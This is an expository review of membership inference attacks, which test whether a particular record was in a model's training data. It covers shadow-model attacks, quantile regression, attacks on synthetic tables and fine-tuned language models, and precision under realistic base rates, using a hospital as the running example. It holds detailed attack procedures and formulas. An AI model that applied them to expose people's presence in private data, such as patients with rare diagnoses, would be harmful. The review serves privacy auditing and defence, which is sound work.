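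Wang and colleagues recovered a strong result under the same mismatch, an AUC of 0.78 to 0.80, by running each of the four attacks six times with different seeds and combining the predictions. However, they set the cut-off for each run using the true membership labels, which a real attacker would not have. The result suggests that the target still leaked information, but an outsider might not be able to extract it this way.

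### The wrong kind of shadow model

In experiments by He and colleagues, an attacker with good data did almost as well without knowing what kind of shadow model to train. Against a ResNet34 target trained on photographs of 20 kinds of places, the attack was 95.4% accurate with shadow models of the same design and 94.7% with the smaller ResNet18. Changing the shadow model's learning rate, batch size or number of passes over the data moved accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% by about one point at most.

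Truex and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with simpler models. They tried every combination of four model types for the target, the shadow model and the attack model. On five of seven datasets, the most accurate attack used a different type for the shadow model than for the target. They inferred that an attacker need not know the target's type. The advantage of the mismatched attacks was tiny, though, and their CIFAR-10 results depend heavily on the target. Each cell below gives the range of attack accuracy across the four types of attack model:

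| Target | Decision-tree shadow models | Nearest-neighbor shadow models | Logistic-regression shadow models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | about 90% | 82–90% | 60–91% |
| Nearest neighbor | 50–55% | 68–70% | 55–65% |
| Logistic regression | 50–54% | 60–64% | 61–68% |

A decision tree sorts records through a series of yes-or-no questions and can add a branch to fit one unusual training record. This makes it very vulnerable, and attacks using most types of shadow model worked against it. The other two targets leaked less, and attacks on them had accuracy close to random guessing when the shadow models were decision trees. An attacker who picked the wrong type would have concluded that a logistic-regression target was safe, even though the right type would have identified members with up to 68% accuracy.

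### Shadow data with a missing class

*Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (Thaker, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who has no examples of the kind of record being tested. Its main case is an auditor checking whether a developer trained an image model on child sexual abuse material. The law tightly restricts who may hold such images, so the auditor cannot train shadow models on them. An outsider with many chest X-rays but none showing a certain rare disease would have a similar problem.

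In tests on CIFAR-100, the researchers grouped the images into 20 broad classes and trained the target model on all 20. The attacker had images from 19 classes and had to find training members from the twentieth. They repeated this for each class in turn. On average, offline LiRA with 16 shadow models identified 1.4% of members at an FPR of 1%, where guessing would identify 1%. It often did worse than applying a single loss cut-off to all images.

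LiRA failed because its shadow models were trained without the missing class and so learned never to predict it. Suppose the class is a rare lung disease, and two patients who have it were not in the hospital's training data. The hospital's model has learned the disease from other patients and gives each X-ray a 90% chance of showing it, a stretched score of 2.2. The shadow models give the first patient's X-ray a 0.01% chance, a score of −9.2, and the second's 0.0001%, or −13.8. Both patients look like members because the hospital's model is far more confident than any shadow model. The second looks even more like a member, for reasons unrelated to the hospital's training data.

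RMIA has the same weakness. When its "out" models give a label no probability, the correction formula with *a* = 0.3 sets the typical confidence to 0.35 for every record in the class, so the attack can no longer adjust for how easy or hard each record is. Thaker and colleagues gave RMIA some comparison records from the missing class, which a real attacker would not have, and it still often did worse than LiRA.

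They also tested whether the attack did poorly only because its score used a label the shadow models had not been trained on. They replaced the score with the gap between the model's two highest outputs, regardless of which labels those outputs belonged to. The shadow-model attack then did even worse on CINIC-10.

An adaptive attacker, as Du and colleagues use the term, might partly avoid the problem, because some shadow models would train on the records under test, which would include a few examples of the class. Thaker and colleagues rule this out by forbidding their auditor to train on the images.

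A class missing from the shadow data is a different problem from an odd record in a familiar class. Wang and colleagues put 300 deliberately mislabeled CIFAR-10 images into a target's training data. LiRA and difficulty calibration identified nearly all of them as members, because the target had memorized the wrong labels while the shadow models gave those labels low probability. The attack by Shokri and colleagues did worse on these images than on ordinary ones because its attack model had not been trained on anything like them. But all 300 images were members, so the test could not reveal false alarms, which are the main problem when a class is missing.

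### How quantile regression works

Thaker and colleagues got better results with quantile regression, a membership attack without shadow models that Bertran and colleagues introduced in 2023. The attacker follows three steps:

1. They query the target with many records that it did not train on, and note the score for each.
2. They train a second model to look at a record and predict a cut-off that only a small share α of similar non-members would exceed.
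3. They query the target with the record they care about, and flag it if its score is above the predicted cut-off.

The second model learns by minimizing the pinball loss. If it predicts a cut-off *q* and the record's actual score is *s*, the loss is:

(1 − α)(s − q) if s is at or above q

α(q − s) if s is below q

With α at 1%, the penalty per point is 99 times as large for a cut-off that is too low as for one that is too high. The model therefore raises the cut-off until only about 1% of scores exceed it. At that level, raising it slightly would add a penalty of 0.01 per point for each of the 99% of records below it and remove 0.99 per point for each of the 1% above it, and the two totals are equal.

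The pinball loss is hard to minimize in practice, so the researchers trained the model to predict a mean and a variance for each image's score. They then calculated the cut-off from these values, assuming a normal curve. If the model predicts a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 for the patient's X-ray, the 1% cut-off is about 6.3. The score was the gap between the target's two highest outputs, which can be calculated without the true label.

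Quantile regression identified an average of 3.8% of members of the missing CIFAR-100 class at an FPR of 1%, compared with LiRA's 1.4%. For one class, it found 11 times as many members as LiRA. The advantage probably comes from querying the real target, which was trained on the missing class. The second model can also learn features that make any image easy or hard, such as a plain background, and apply them to a class it has never seen. It takes only about 12 minutes to train for CIFAR-100.

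These percentages come from small counts. A typical test had about 1,245 members and 500 non-members, so LiRA found about 17 members and quantile regression about 47, each with 5 false alarms. The researchers also measured the 1% FPR on the missing class, but a real auditor without examples of that class could not check the cut-off that way.

Further tests gave similar results:

- On Texas hospital records with 10 of the 100 procedures missing, quantile regression found up to twice as many members as RMIA at an FPR of 1%.
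- On a text classifier with 2 of 20 discussion topics missing, it found up to six times as many.
- On ImageNet, it found about 3.8% of members of the missing classes whether the attacker lacked 100 of the 1,000 classes or 900.
- With all ImageNet classes present but only 10 images of each, it found 3.9% of members, compared with 9.0% when it had about 400 of each.

The advantage was small on CINIC-10. Thaker and colleagues offer a partial explanation in a theorem about when a promised FPR carries over to unseen classes. Roughly, it carries over if a weighted sum of the second model's learned features can account for the difference between the attacker's data and the full data. They estimated how closely each dataset met this condition. The fit was worst on CINIC-10, where the attacker lacked one class in ten, and best on ImageNet. The estimate is rough because they compressed all the features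 into two dimensions.

### Why do the results disagree?

Wang and colleagues found that the source of the shadow data was decisive, whereas He and colleagues found that it hardly mattered. Overfitting may explain the disagreement. If the target model treats members and non-members very differently, the attack can work even when the shadow models imitate the target poorly, but if the difference is small, errors in the shadow models can hide it.

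The formula behind another attack, BASE, shows how this could happen. Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*, derived BASE from the best possible guess about membership and report that it matches or beats LiRA and RMIA with less computation. Leaving out a constant that reflects the base rate, its score for an ordinary record is:

score = log(target's confidence) − log(average confidence of the shadow models)

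In an invented example, a badly overfitted target gives members 99.9% confidence and non-members 5%, so the first term of the score differs by about 3.0 between the two groups. A target that generalizes well might give 95% and 90%, which makes the first term differ by only 0.05. If unsuitable shadow data lowers the shadow models' average confidence on one record from 90% to 80%, that record's score rises by 0.12. This is trivial compared with the first target's difference of 3.0, but more than twice the second target's difference. The harm comes from errors that differ between records, because moving every record's score by the same amount would not change their ranking or the AUC.

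Much of the evidence fits. The CIFAR-100 targets that He and colleagues attacked with internet images had an accuracy gap of about 68 points, while Wang and colleagues' CINIC-10 targets had a gap of about 20. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Truex and colleagues, attacks on the very vulnerable decision tree were at least 60% accurate with every type of shadow model, while attacks on the nearest-neighbor and logistic-regression targets were close to guessing with some types. However, He and colleagues found that the accuracy gap is an imperfect guide, because their attacks kept improving after the gap had stopped growing. On CIFAR-10, the success of one attack correlated at 0.76 with the accuracy gap, but at 0.99 with a measure of how much the target's outputs differed between members and non-members.

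The tests that varied the amount of shadow data don't fit as well. With plentiful shadow data, Abdollahi and colleagues' attack on AlexNet was more successful on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, but only the CIFAR-100 attack collapsed when they cut the data. Evidently, a clear difference between members and non-members does not help an attacker who has too little data to learn it.

The choice of metric might also explain some of the disagreement, since average accuracy can hide failures at a low FPR. In Thaker and colleagues' tests on images, for example, quantile regression clearly won at an FPR of 1%, but its AUC was no better than RMIA's on CINIC-10 and the comparison was inconclusive on CIFAR-100. In Wang and colleagues' mismatch test, however, the AUC also fell to 0.5, so that failure would have been obvious on any metric.

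The studies also used different attacks. The attack by He and colleagues learned one general rule from the shadow models, while LiRA sets a separate standard for each record, which probably makes it more sensitive to a mismatch. This difference cannot fully explain the results, because the loss trajectory attack also learns a general rule and failed along with the others. However, that attack also trains copies of the target on the attacker's own data to see how the loss changes over time, so unsuitable data could harm both the copies and the rule.

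Knolle and colleagues' attack on public chest X-ray models falls between the two extremes. It used a comparison model trained on a different collection and did somewhat better than guessing.

A direct test of the overfitting explanation would use one attack, one training set and two shadow datasets, one from the same source as the training set and one from elsewhere. It would train several targets on the same records, from badly overfitted to well generalized, and attack each using both shadow datasets. If the explanation is right, the two attacks should do about equally well on the most overfitted target, and the gap between them should grow as overfitting falls. The experiments by He and colleagues varied the source and the overfitting separately, and Wang and colleagues reported the mismatch for only one set-up. Thaker and colleagues came closest to this test by attacking targets with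 increasingly strong limits on overfitting while a class was missing. As the limits increased, quantile regression's TPR at an FPR of 1% fell from 4.6% to 2.5% and then to about the level of guessing, but the comparison did not include shadow-model attacks.

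## Can an attacker make shadow data without having similar records?

An attacker who cannot collect records like the target's might be able to make them. If this is easy, assuming that the attacker has shadow data excludes few attackers, and a hospital gains little protection from similar records being hard to find. The attacker usually makes the records using the target itself, either from its answers to queries or from artificial records that its owner has published.

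### Searching for records the target recognizes

Shokri and colleagues tried this in the first shadow-model paper, against Google's model of 100 shopping styles. The attacker knew only that each record was a list of 600 ones and zeros, and searched for records that the target classified with some confidence, on the theory that these would resemble the training data. For each record, the attacker:

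1. Picks a shopping style, fills in the 600 features at random, and asks the target how confident it is in that style.
2. Flips 128 randomly chosen features and queries again, keeping the change unless the confidence falls.
3. Halves the number of flipped features after ten rejected changes in a row, down to a minimum of four.
4. Once the target ranks the style first with more than 20% confidence, accepts the record with a probability equal to that confidence, or else keeps searching.

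The finished records become the shadow dataset. The target is fairly confident about all of them, so the attack model can't simply learn that a confident answer means membership.

A second method uses statistics about the population, such as the share of customers who buy each product. The attacker draws each feature separately, which ignores that people buy some products together. The table compares both methods with real shadow data. The tests used equal numbers of members and non-members, so the false positive rates follow from the other two columns.

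| Source of shadow data | Precision | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 93.5% | 99.4% | about 7% |
| Population statistics | 79.5% | 99.1% | about 26% |
| Search using the target | 89.6% | 52.6% | about 6% |

The attack was almost as precise with records found by the search as with real data, but it missed nearly half of the members. Precision was below 10% for a few rare shopping styles, each of which made up less than 0.6% of the training data. The target had been trained on too few examples of these styles to guide the search. In a hospital, patients with rare diagnoses would be the hardest to attack this way, although exposing them might do the most harm.

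Shokri and colleagues also gave the attacker noisy versions of real records. On the Bangkok check-in data, altering 10% of the features lowered precision from 67.8% to 66.6%, and altering 20% lowered it to 61.3%. The attack can tolerate errors in the records, but the attacker still has to start with real records from the right population.

The search doesn't extend easily to other kinds of data. In *Synthetic is all you need*, Guépin, Meeus and colleagues (2023) cite *ML-Leaks* (2018) for the finding that it works only on binary records. Shokri and colleagues themselves warned that it might fail on high-resolution images because there are too many possible inputs to explore. That would include the chest X-rays. *ML-Leaks* instead trained the shadow model on a different dataset, much like the later attacks that used images from the internet.

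### Attacking a table of artificial patients

The hospital might publish synthetic data instead of putting a classifier online. This would be a table of artificial patients with the same statistical patterns as the real ones. A program called a generator learns these patterns from the real records and then produces artificial records. The attacker wants to know whether the generator learned from a particular patient's record.

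The usual attack starts with real auxiliary data from the same population. The attacker draws many shadow datasets from it, adding the patient's record to half of them and a random record to the other half. They train a generator on each dataset and use it to produce a synthetic table. They then train a classifier to tell which tables came from generators that had been trained on the patient's record, and apply it to the published table. In one version, the attacker describes each table with up to 100,000 counts, such as how many artificial people share the patient's age, region and occupation.

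Guépin and colleagues tested whether the attacker could replace the real auxiliary data with synthetic data. They used records from the 2011 UK census and the 1994 US census, and two generators, Synthpop, which uses decision trees, and BayNet, which uses a network of conditional probabilities. Each private dataset had 1,000 records. For each census, they attacked the ten records that differed most from their nearest neighbors. They tested the attack on 100 synthetic tables per record, with the record in the private data for half of them.

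The first attacker had real auxiliary data. The second had access to the hospital's generator and drew 20,000 extra records from it. The third had only the published table, so they trained a second generator on it and built the shadow datasets from that generator's output. The table below gives average accuracy for the count-based attack and for one using a neural network that takes the synthetic records directly as input. Guessing would give 50%.

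| What the attacker has | Count-based attack | Neural-network attack |
|---|---|---|
| Real auxiliary data | about 77% | about 72% |
| Access to the generator | 65.5% | 63.3% |
| Only the published table | 62.8% | 60.2% |
| Hypothetical upper bound | 85.8% | 81.2% |

The count-based attacker did about 12 points worse without the real data, and less than 3 points worse still without access to the generator as well. Anyone who downloads the table can therefore do somewhat better than guessing. Guépin and colleagues argue that this brings the attack closer to the means "reasonably likely" to be used, which is the test in EU data protection law. But the attacker still has to know the patient's full record and which type of generator the owner used. The results are also for the ten most unusual people in each census sample, and an ordinary person would probably be harder to identify.

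### The double-counting problem

Using the target's own output as shadow data causes part of the lost accuracy. Suppose, for example, that the patient has a very unusual record, and that a generator produces three similar artificial patients if it was trained on that record and none if it wasn't. If the patient was in the hospital's data, the published table contains the three artificial patients, and every shadow dataset built from the table starts with them.

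A shadow generator trained without the real record will then produce about three similar patients anyway, and one trained with it might produce six. The attacker's classifier learns to label the record "out" when there are three similar patients and "in" when there are six. The published table contains three, so the classifier wrongly labels the record "out". Guépin and colleagues call this double counting. It affects only members, because a non-member's record was not used to produce the table.

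To measure its effect, they gave a hypothetical attacker shadow data from a generator that had never seen the patient. If the patient was a member, they replaced the patient's record with another, retrained the generator and used its output as shadow data. Accuracy rose from 65.5% to 85.8%, higher than with real auxiliary data.

A real attacker could not do this, because only the owner can retrain the generator on the private data without one patient. The upper bound also probably overstates what fixing the flaw would achieve, because the hypothetical attacker's shadow data comes from a generator trained on the other 999 private records and so reflects the people in the private dataset, while real auxiliary data comes from other people. Guépin and colleagues suggest that an attacker could delete the artificial records closest to the patient before building the shadow datasets, but they did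 not test this and warn that it might distort the data.

### Later attacks on synthetic data

Later papers often say that an attacker who sees only the published data has "no-box" access. The term can mislead because it describes only the attacker's access to the generator, not what other data the attacker has. *TAMIS* (2025) notes that DOMIAS, a well-known no-box attack, requires auxiliary data. The attacker in *MIA-EPT* (2025) relies on the published table and never queries the generator, but has a shadow dataset from the same distribution and knows the generator's architecture. *ReMIA* (2026) still describes auxiliary data from the same distribution as part of the common set-up.

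An attacker also has to choose a method without knowing which will work. *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (Ward and Wang, 2025) compares attacks across many generators and datasets, finds that none is always best, and recommends combining several. *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks* (2025) reports that its no-box attack, Gen-LRA, ranked first more than twice as often as any competitor across 35 datasets and nine types of generator. Gen-LRA's advantage was greatest when the generator had nearly memorized its training data.

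For synthetic databases with several linked tables, such as patients and their visits, *Finding Connections* (2026) concludes that existing attacks had failed to exploit the links. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) applies these methods to another kind of output, counterfactuals, which are altered records that show a person what would have changed a model's decision about them.

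### Text that the target writes itself

An attacker can ask a language model to produce shadow data. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes a public language model (trains it further) on its own discharge letters. An attacker has a copy of one patient's letter and wants to know if the hospital trained on it. The standard approach compares how probable the letter is under the hospital's model and under a reference model trained on similar letters. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) points out that attackers often can't find text that matches the private data closely enough.

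In *Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the target model to generate the reference text. Their attack, SPV-MIA, prompts the target with short snippets of public text and fine-tunes a copy of the original public model on the output to create a reference model. They also changed the membership score, basing it on how much more probable the text being tested is than slightly paraphrased versions of it. The attack compares this measure between the target and reference models.

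Across four models and three collections of news and encyclopedia text, the new attack averaged an AUC of 0.924. An older attack, whose reference model trained on real text from the same collection, averaged about 0.75. The two attacks differ in both reference text and score, so this comparison can't separate the effects of each. A separate test changed only the source of the reference text, and text generated by the target model worked almost as well as real text from the same distribution. Using completely unrelated snippets lowered performance by at most 3.6%.

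Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, ran the released SPV-MIA code and got much weaker results. Against GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the attack identified 17.5% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, where Fu and colleagues had reported 67.3%. Fu and colleagues trained their target model for up to ten passes over the data and updated only a small set of added parameters (LoRA), while Ilić and colleagues made three passes and updated the whole model.

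Ilić and colleagues then dropped the generated text and used the original public model as the reference. This also keeps the hospital's letters out of the reference model's training data. If the target repeats memorized letters when prompted, a reference model trained on its output will learn them too.

Their attack, EZ-MIA, looks only at the places in the letter where the target's top guess for the next token (a word or piece of a word) is wrong. Training pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives it. A token at 95% gets a push of 0.05 and a token at 5% gets a push of 0.95, so the wrong guesses are where training on a letter leaves the clearest trace. The attacker measures how fine-tuning changed the log-probability of each of these tokens and calculates:

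EZ = (sum of the increases) / (sum of the decreases)

If the changes are +0.8, +0.5, +0.3, −0.2 and −0.2, the score is 1.6 / 0.4 = 4, which suggests membership. On the GPT-2 test above, EZ-MIA caught 66.3% of members at an FPR of 1%. A simpler attack that used the same public model but compared average loss caught only 5.2%, so most of the gain came from the score.

The fine-tuning method mattered even more. On a set of news articles, EZ-MIA identified 82.6% of members when all of GPT-2's weights were fine-tuned, but only 1.5% with LoRA. For the larger Llama-2, it identified 99.0% with full fine-tuning and 17.6% with LoRA.

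Other researchers have also used the public model as the reference. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares losses over many short stretches of text and counts each comparison as a vote. Over eleven datasets, this attack caught 14.6% of members at an FPR of 1%, compared with 5.2% for the best earlier attack. *JUMP* (2026) applies a similar comparison to diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

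These attackers don't need similar letters, but they need the target's probability for each token. The best reference is the exact model the hospital started from. Attackers can get both when someone fine-tunes an open model and releases the result. A chat service that returns only text would stop them.

### Imitating the target with fewer models

*Imitative Membership Inference Attack* uses the target's answers to make better shadow models instead of new records. Ordinary shadow models learn how models of this type behave in general, and their scores for one record can vary widely. Imitative models learn to reproduce the particular target's outputs, which makes their scores more stable. The attacker proceeds as follows:

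1. They query the target with their own records and save its probabilities for every class.
2. They train a model on the correct labels for a while, then switch to matching the target's probabilities, with extra weight on the correct class and the likeliest wrong one. This gives an "out" model.
3. They return to the model as it was before the switch and train it on the 100 records per class that the target finds easiest. This gives an "in" model.
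4. They repeat this to get ten pairs of models. The "in" scores of the easy records stand in for the unknown "in" score of the patient's record.

The final score compares two distances, where *s* is the target's score for the record:

Λ = (s − average "out" score)² − (s − average "in" score)²

With the earlier example's score of 4.5 and averages of 2 and 5, this gives 6.25 − 0.25 = 6. A positive result means the target's score is closer to the "in" average. Like RMIA, the attack needs only averages, which helps it work with few models.

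On CIFAR-10, the imitation attack identified 3.4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 0.9% for offline LiRA. It took under 7 hours on one A100 processor, while LiRA took six days. Replacing imitation with ordinary shadow training, with everything else unchanged, lowered the share of members identified to 1.5%.

The attack reduces the need for computing power but not the need for similar records. The attacker can sample from the same distribution as the training data. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the attacker had a pool of 20,000 images, as large as the pool from which the researchers drew the target's training set. When they instead trained the imitative models on the target's answers about ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes, the attack performed noticeably worse, especially at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

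### What the substitutes cost

Only some of these methods let an attacker do without similar records, and they shift the cost to different places:

| Substitute | Effect on the attack | Queries to the target | Models to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records found by search | Catches 53% of members instead of 99%, at a similar FPR | About 4.7 million | 8 shadow models |
| Published synthetic table | Accuracy falls from about 77% to 63% | None | 2,000 shadow generators, plus one to make the shadow data |
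| Text written by the target | AUC slightly lower than with same-distribution text | 1,000 to 10,000, plus dozens for each text tested | One fine-tuned language model |
| Original public model | Not compared directly with similar text | One for each text tested | None |

The search needed an average of 156 queries for each of its 30,000 artificial records. At one query per second, that would take 54 days, and it could be impractical if the service charges for queries or limits them. An attacker who already has shadow data needs to query the target only once per person.

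For synthetic tables, researchers do much of the extra computing. Shadow data made from one published table can't be used to test another, so a researcher who tests 100 tables has to train 200,000 shadow generators. With real auxiliary data, the researcher could use the same 2,000 generators for all 100 tables. An attacker interested in one patient and one table trains about 2,000 with either kind of data.

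None of the substitutes suits the hospital's X-ray classifier well. The classifier doesn't generate images, and the search would probably fail on them. The outsider would still need X-rays from another source.

An attacker without similar records also has trouble choosing a cut-off. Ilić and colleagues measured their 1% FPR on 10,000 known non-member texts from the same collections as the members. An attacker without such texts can rank letters from most to least suspicious but doesn't know which score corresponds to 1%. Using a cut-off from other texts is risky. In one test with texts of varying length, the non-members that EZ-MIA wrongly flagged averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all non-members, so a cut-off chosen on long articles could produce many more false alarms on short letters.

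## How often is an attack right when it names a training record?

The likelihood ratio of 20 in the worked example of LiRA makes membership 95% likely only if the outsider started from even odds. Suppose the hospital trained on 10,000 people from a city of a million, and the outsider knows only that the patient lives there. The odds of membership then start at 1 to 99, and a likelihood ratio of 20 raises them to 20 to 99, or about a 17% chance.

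### Precision and the base rate

The base rate is the share of members among the records the attacker considers, here 1%. Precision is the share of flagged records that are members. If π is the base rate:

precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

An attack's precision is the number of members it flags divided by the total number of people it flags. Researchers had tested attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members until Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2021) introduced skewed base rates in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*. In their example of an epidemic, the members are patients whom a hospital admitted with symptoms, and the non-members are the rest of the city.

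Published results for LiRA on CIFAR-10 show how much this matters. At an FPR of 0.1%, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, measured a TPR of 10.268% against models trained in the standard way. Against models that started from a pretrained network and used strong measures to limit overfitting, the TPR was 0.521%. The table applies these rates to 100,000 candidates:

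| Target | Base rate | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 50% | 5,134 | 50 | 99% |
| Standard training | 10% | 1,027 | 90 | 92% |
| Standard training | 1% | 103 | 99 | 51% |
| Pretrained, less overfitted | 50% | 261 | 50 | 84% |
| Pretrained, less overfitted | 10% | 52 | 90 | 37% |
| Pretrained, less overfitted | 1% | 5 | 99 | 5% |

The TPR, FPR and AUC do not depend on the base rate, so a paper that reports only those leaves the reader to work out the precision. At a base rate of 1%, an attack with an FPR of 0.1% would have a precision of only 91%, even if it caught every member.

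*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* requires a precision of at least 95% at a base rate of 10%, because people flagged by a less reliable attack could plausibly deny being in the data. By the formula, the TPR must then be at least 171 times the FPR, or 1,881 times at a base rate of 1%. In the table, the TPR is 103 times the FPR for the first target and 5 times for the second.

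### High precision for a handful of records

Some attacks stay precise at a low base rate by flagging very few records. Jayaraman and colleagues tested this on neural networks that each trained on 10,000 shopping records or news articles. They compared the simple loss attack with two new ones:

- Merlin adds slight random noise to a record 100 times and counts how often the loss rises. Training tends to leave members near a low point of the loss, where most changes make it worse.
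- Morgan flags a record only if it passes Merlin's test and its loss is neither too high nor extremely low.

Morgan's lower limit on the loss may look odd, since members usually have low losses, but so do easy non-members. On the shopping data, almost 10% of non-members had a loss of zero, so no cut-off on loss alone could bring the FPR much below 10%. The table shows the highest average precision each attack reached:

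| Attack | Shopping, equal numbers | Shopping, 10 non-members per member | News, equal numbers | News, 10 non-members per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss attack | 73% | 21% | 58% | 12% |
| Merlin | 93% | 70% | 99% | 74% |
| Morgan | 98% | 98% | 100% | 93% |

With ten non-members per member, Morgan identified an average of about 8 of the 10,000 members in each dataset. With so few identified, one or two false alarms could change the precision a lot, and on the news articles precision varied by about 10 points between runs. Still, *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) argues that high precision is enough to compromise the privacy of a small group, even if the attack misses nearly everyone else.

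These targets were badly overfitted, however. They classified every training record correctly but only 71% of new shopping records and 84% of new articles.

### Does the attack need an overfitted target?

Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos (2023), in *Membership Inference is Harder Than Previously Thought*, argue that results on overfitted models are poor evidence about models in real use, because a model that does badly on new data has no practical use. They attacked models that generalized well and gave the attacker an unusual advantage, of the kind a data breach might expose. The attacker knew whether each of up to 15,000 CIFAR-10 images was in the training data, as half of them were, and could train an attack model directly on the target's outputs for those images.

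This attacker was right 55.4% of the time on average, and 58% at best, against VGG-11, a widely used network design. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Knowing the membership status of more images did not help. An attacker who had no membership labels and sorted the outputs into two clusters averaged 53.6%. Results were similar for deeper networks and for other image, text and tabular data.

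But the test could not show whether a few records were highly exposed, because it measured average accuracy on balanced data and the attack applied one rule to every image without adjusting for its difficulty. Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos accept that outliers can remain vulnerable in a model that generalizes well, and that overfitting is sufficient but not necessary for an attack.

*Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (2018) had already found such outliers. Its attacker first looks for records likely to have an unusual influence on a model, then attacks only those. Precision was 74% on census records, 89% on cancer data and 93% on handwritten digits, while an earlier shadow-model attack stayed below 70% on the same records. Very few records qualified. For models trained on Google's service, the method selected 7 of 20,000 census records and one handwritten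 digit image.

### The 2026 re-test of LiRA

Jebreel and colleagues combined these concerns in one experiment. They kept the attacker strong, with 256 shadow models, data from the same distribution as the target model's, and a training procedure that closely imitated the target's. They varied how the owner trained the target, how the attacker set the cut-off, and the share of candidates that were members.

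Besides CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they used a collection of German traffic signs and the shopping records with 100 customer styles. They trained the targets in up to three ways:

1. Standard training copied the set-up of the original LiRA experiments, which already included flipped, shifted and partly masked copies of the images.
2. Anti-overfitting training added stronger measures. For images, these included rotating them, changing their colors and mixing parts of different pictures. The models also randomly switched off some of their units during training (dropout), and a stronger penalty kept their parameters small.
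3. Transfer learning applied similar measures to a network that had already trained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned it for only five passes over the data.

The table gives results for online LiRA at an FPR of 0.1%, with the cut-off still set in the attacker's favor. The loss ratio is the model's average loss on new data divided by its average loss on training data.

| Target | Accuracy on new data | Loss ratio | TPR |
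|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 93.6% | 71.0 | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10, anti-overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10, transfer learning | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 69.3% | 10.2 | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100, anti-overfitting | 68.2% | 1.5 | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100, transfer learning | 83.6% | 1.8 | 2.4% |
| Traffic signs, standard | 98.7% | 1.4 | 0.3% |
| Traffic signs, transfer learning | 98.9% | 1.0 | 0.1% |
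| Shopping, standard | 94.9% | 1.7 | 4.5% |
| Shopping, anti-overfitting | 93.2% | 1.2 | 0.8% |

When the owner limited overfitting, the attack identified far fewer members and the models lost little or no accuracy. Transfer learning made the models both more accurate and harder to attack. This matters for an outsider attacking the hospital because developers of medical models often start from pretrained networks when they have little data.

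The drop on CIFAR-10 is a little smaller if the attacker switches to the version of LiRA that uses one standard deviation for all records. That version did slightly worse against standard models but better against the less overfitted ones, with a TPR of 0.8% instead of 0.5% after transfer learning. The attacker would therefore lose about 92% of the original TPR instead of 95%.

### The loss ratio as a warning sign

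The standard CIFAR-10 models classified 99.9% of training images and 93.6% of new ones correctly, so by accuracy they appear to generalize well. The gap of about 6 points is slightly smaller than that of the VGG-11 network in the 2023 study, yet LiRA identified one member in ten with very few false alarms. The loss ratio of 71 shows that the models were far more certain about the images they had trained on, a difference that accuracy doesn't measure.

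Across 41 ways of training a model, the loss ratio had a rank correlation of 0.78 with online LiRA's true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A hospital could calculate the ratio in minutes from its own training and test data, without training any shadow models.

A low ratio does not prove that a model is safe, though. Among the models in the table with ratios below 2, the attack's TPR ranges from 0.1% to 4.5%, and the shopping model with a ratio of 1.7 leaked more than the CIFAR-10 model with a ratio of 1.9. A ratio near 1 can also mean that the model has learned too little to be useful. Because the ratio is an average, it can be low even when the model has memorized a few patients' records.

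Jebreel and colleagues consider it a paradox that the models most vulnerable to LiRA are the least suitable for sensitive uses, which demand accuracy on new cases. They also list conditions under which the leakage could return, including scarce data, rare classes and differences between the training data and new data. Hospitals often face all three. Given how exposed some patients were in the medical tests by Knolle and colleagues, the results for traffic signs may not apply to medicine.

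### Setting the cut-off without the target's data

In most studies, the researcher knows which records the target trained on and uses this to find the cut-off that gives the desired FPR. A real attacker doesn't have this information. Jayaraman and colleagues describe what the attacker can do instead:

1. Train a model on their own data, imitating the target as closely as possible.
2. Attack that model, whose members they know.
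3. Find the cut-off that catches the most members without exceeding the chosen FPR.
4. Use the same cut-off on the real target.

Jebreel and colleagues used each of their 256 models in turn as the target and set the cut-off to the median of those from the other 255. They aimed for an FPR of 0.001%, which is too low for the data to measure, because each CIFAR-10 target had about 25,000 non-members and 0.001% of that is a quarter of a false alarm. A researcher who sets the cut-off on the target itself places it above the highest-scoring non-member, gets no false alarms and reports 100% precision at any base rate.

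The CIFAR-10 results were less clear with cut-offs from shadow models. The precision figures below are averaged over the targets, so they don't follow directly from the average TPR and FPR.

| Target training | Standard deviation in LiRA | TPR | FPR | Precision at 10% base rate | Precision at 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | One per record | 3.99% | 0.002% | 99% | 95% |
| Standard | Shared | 2.91% | 0.002% | 99% | 93% |
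| Anti-overfitting | One per record | 0.22% | 0.033% | 91% | 67% |
| Anti-overfitting | Shared | 0.64% | 0.002% | 97% | 80% |
| Transfer learning | One per record | 0.08% | 0.017% | 71% | 49% |
| Transfer learning | Shared | 0.08% | 0.002% | 84% | 59% |

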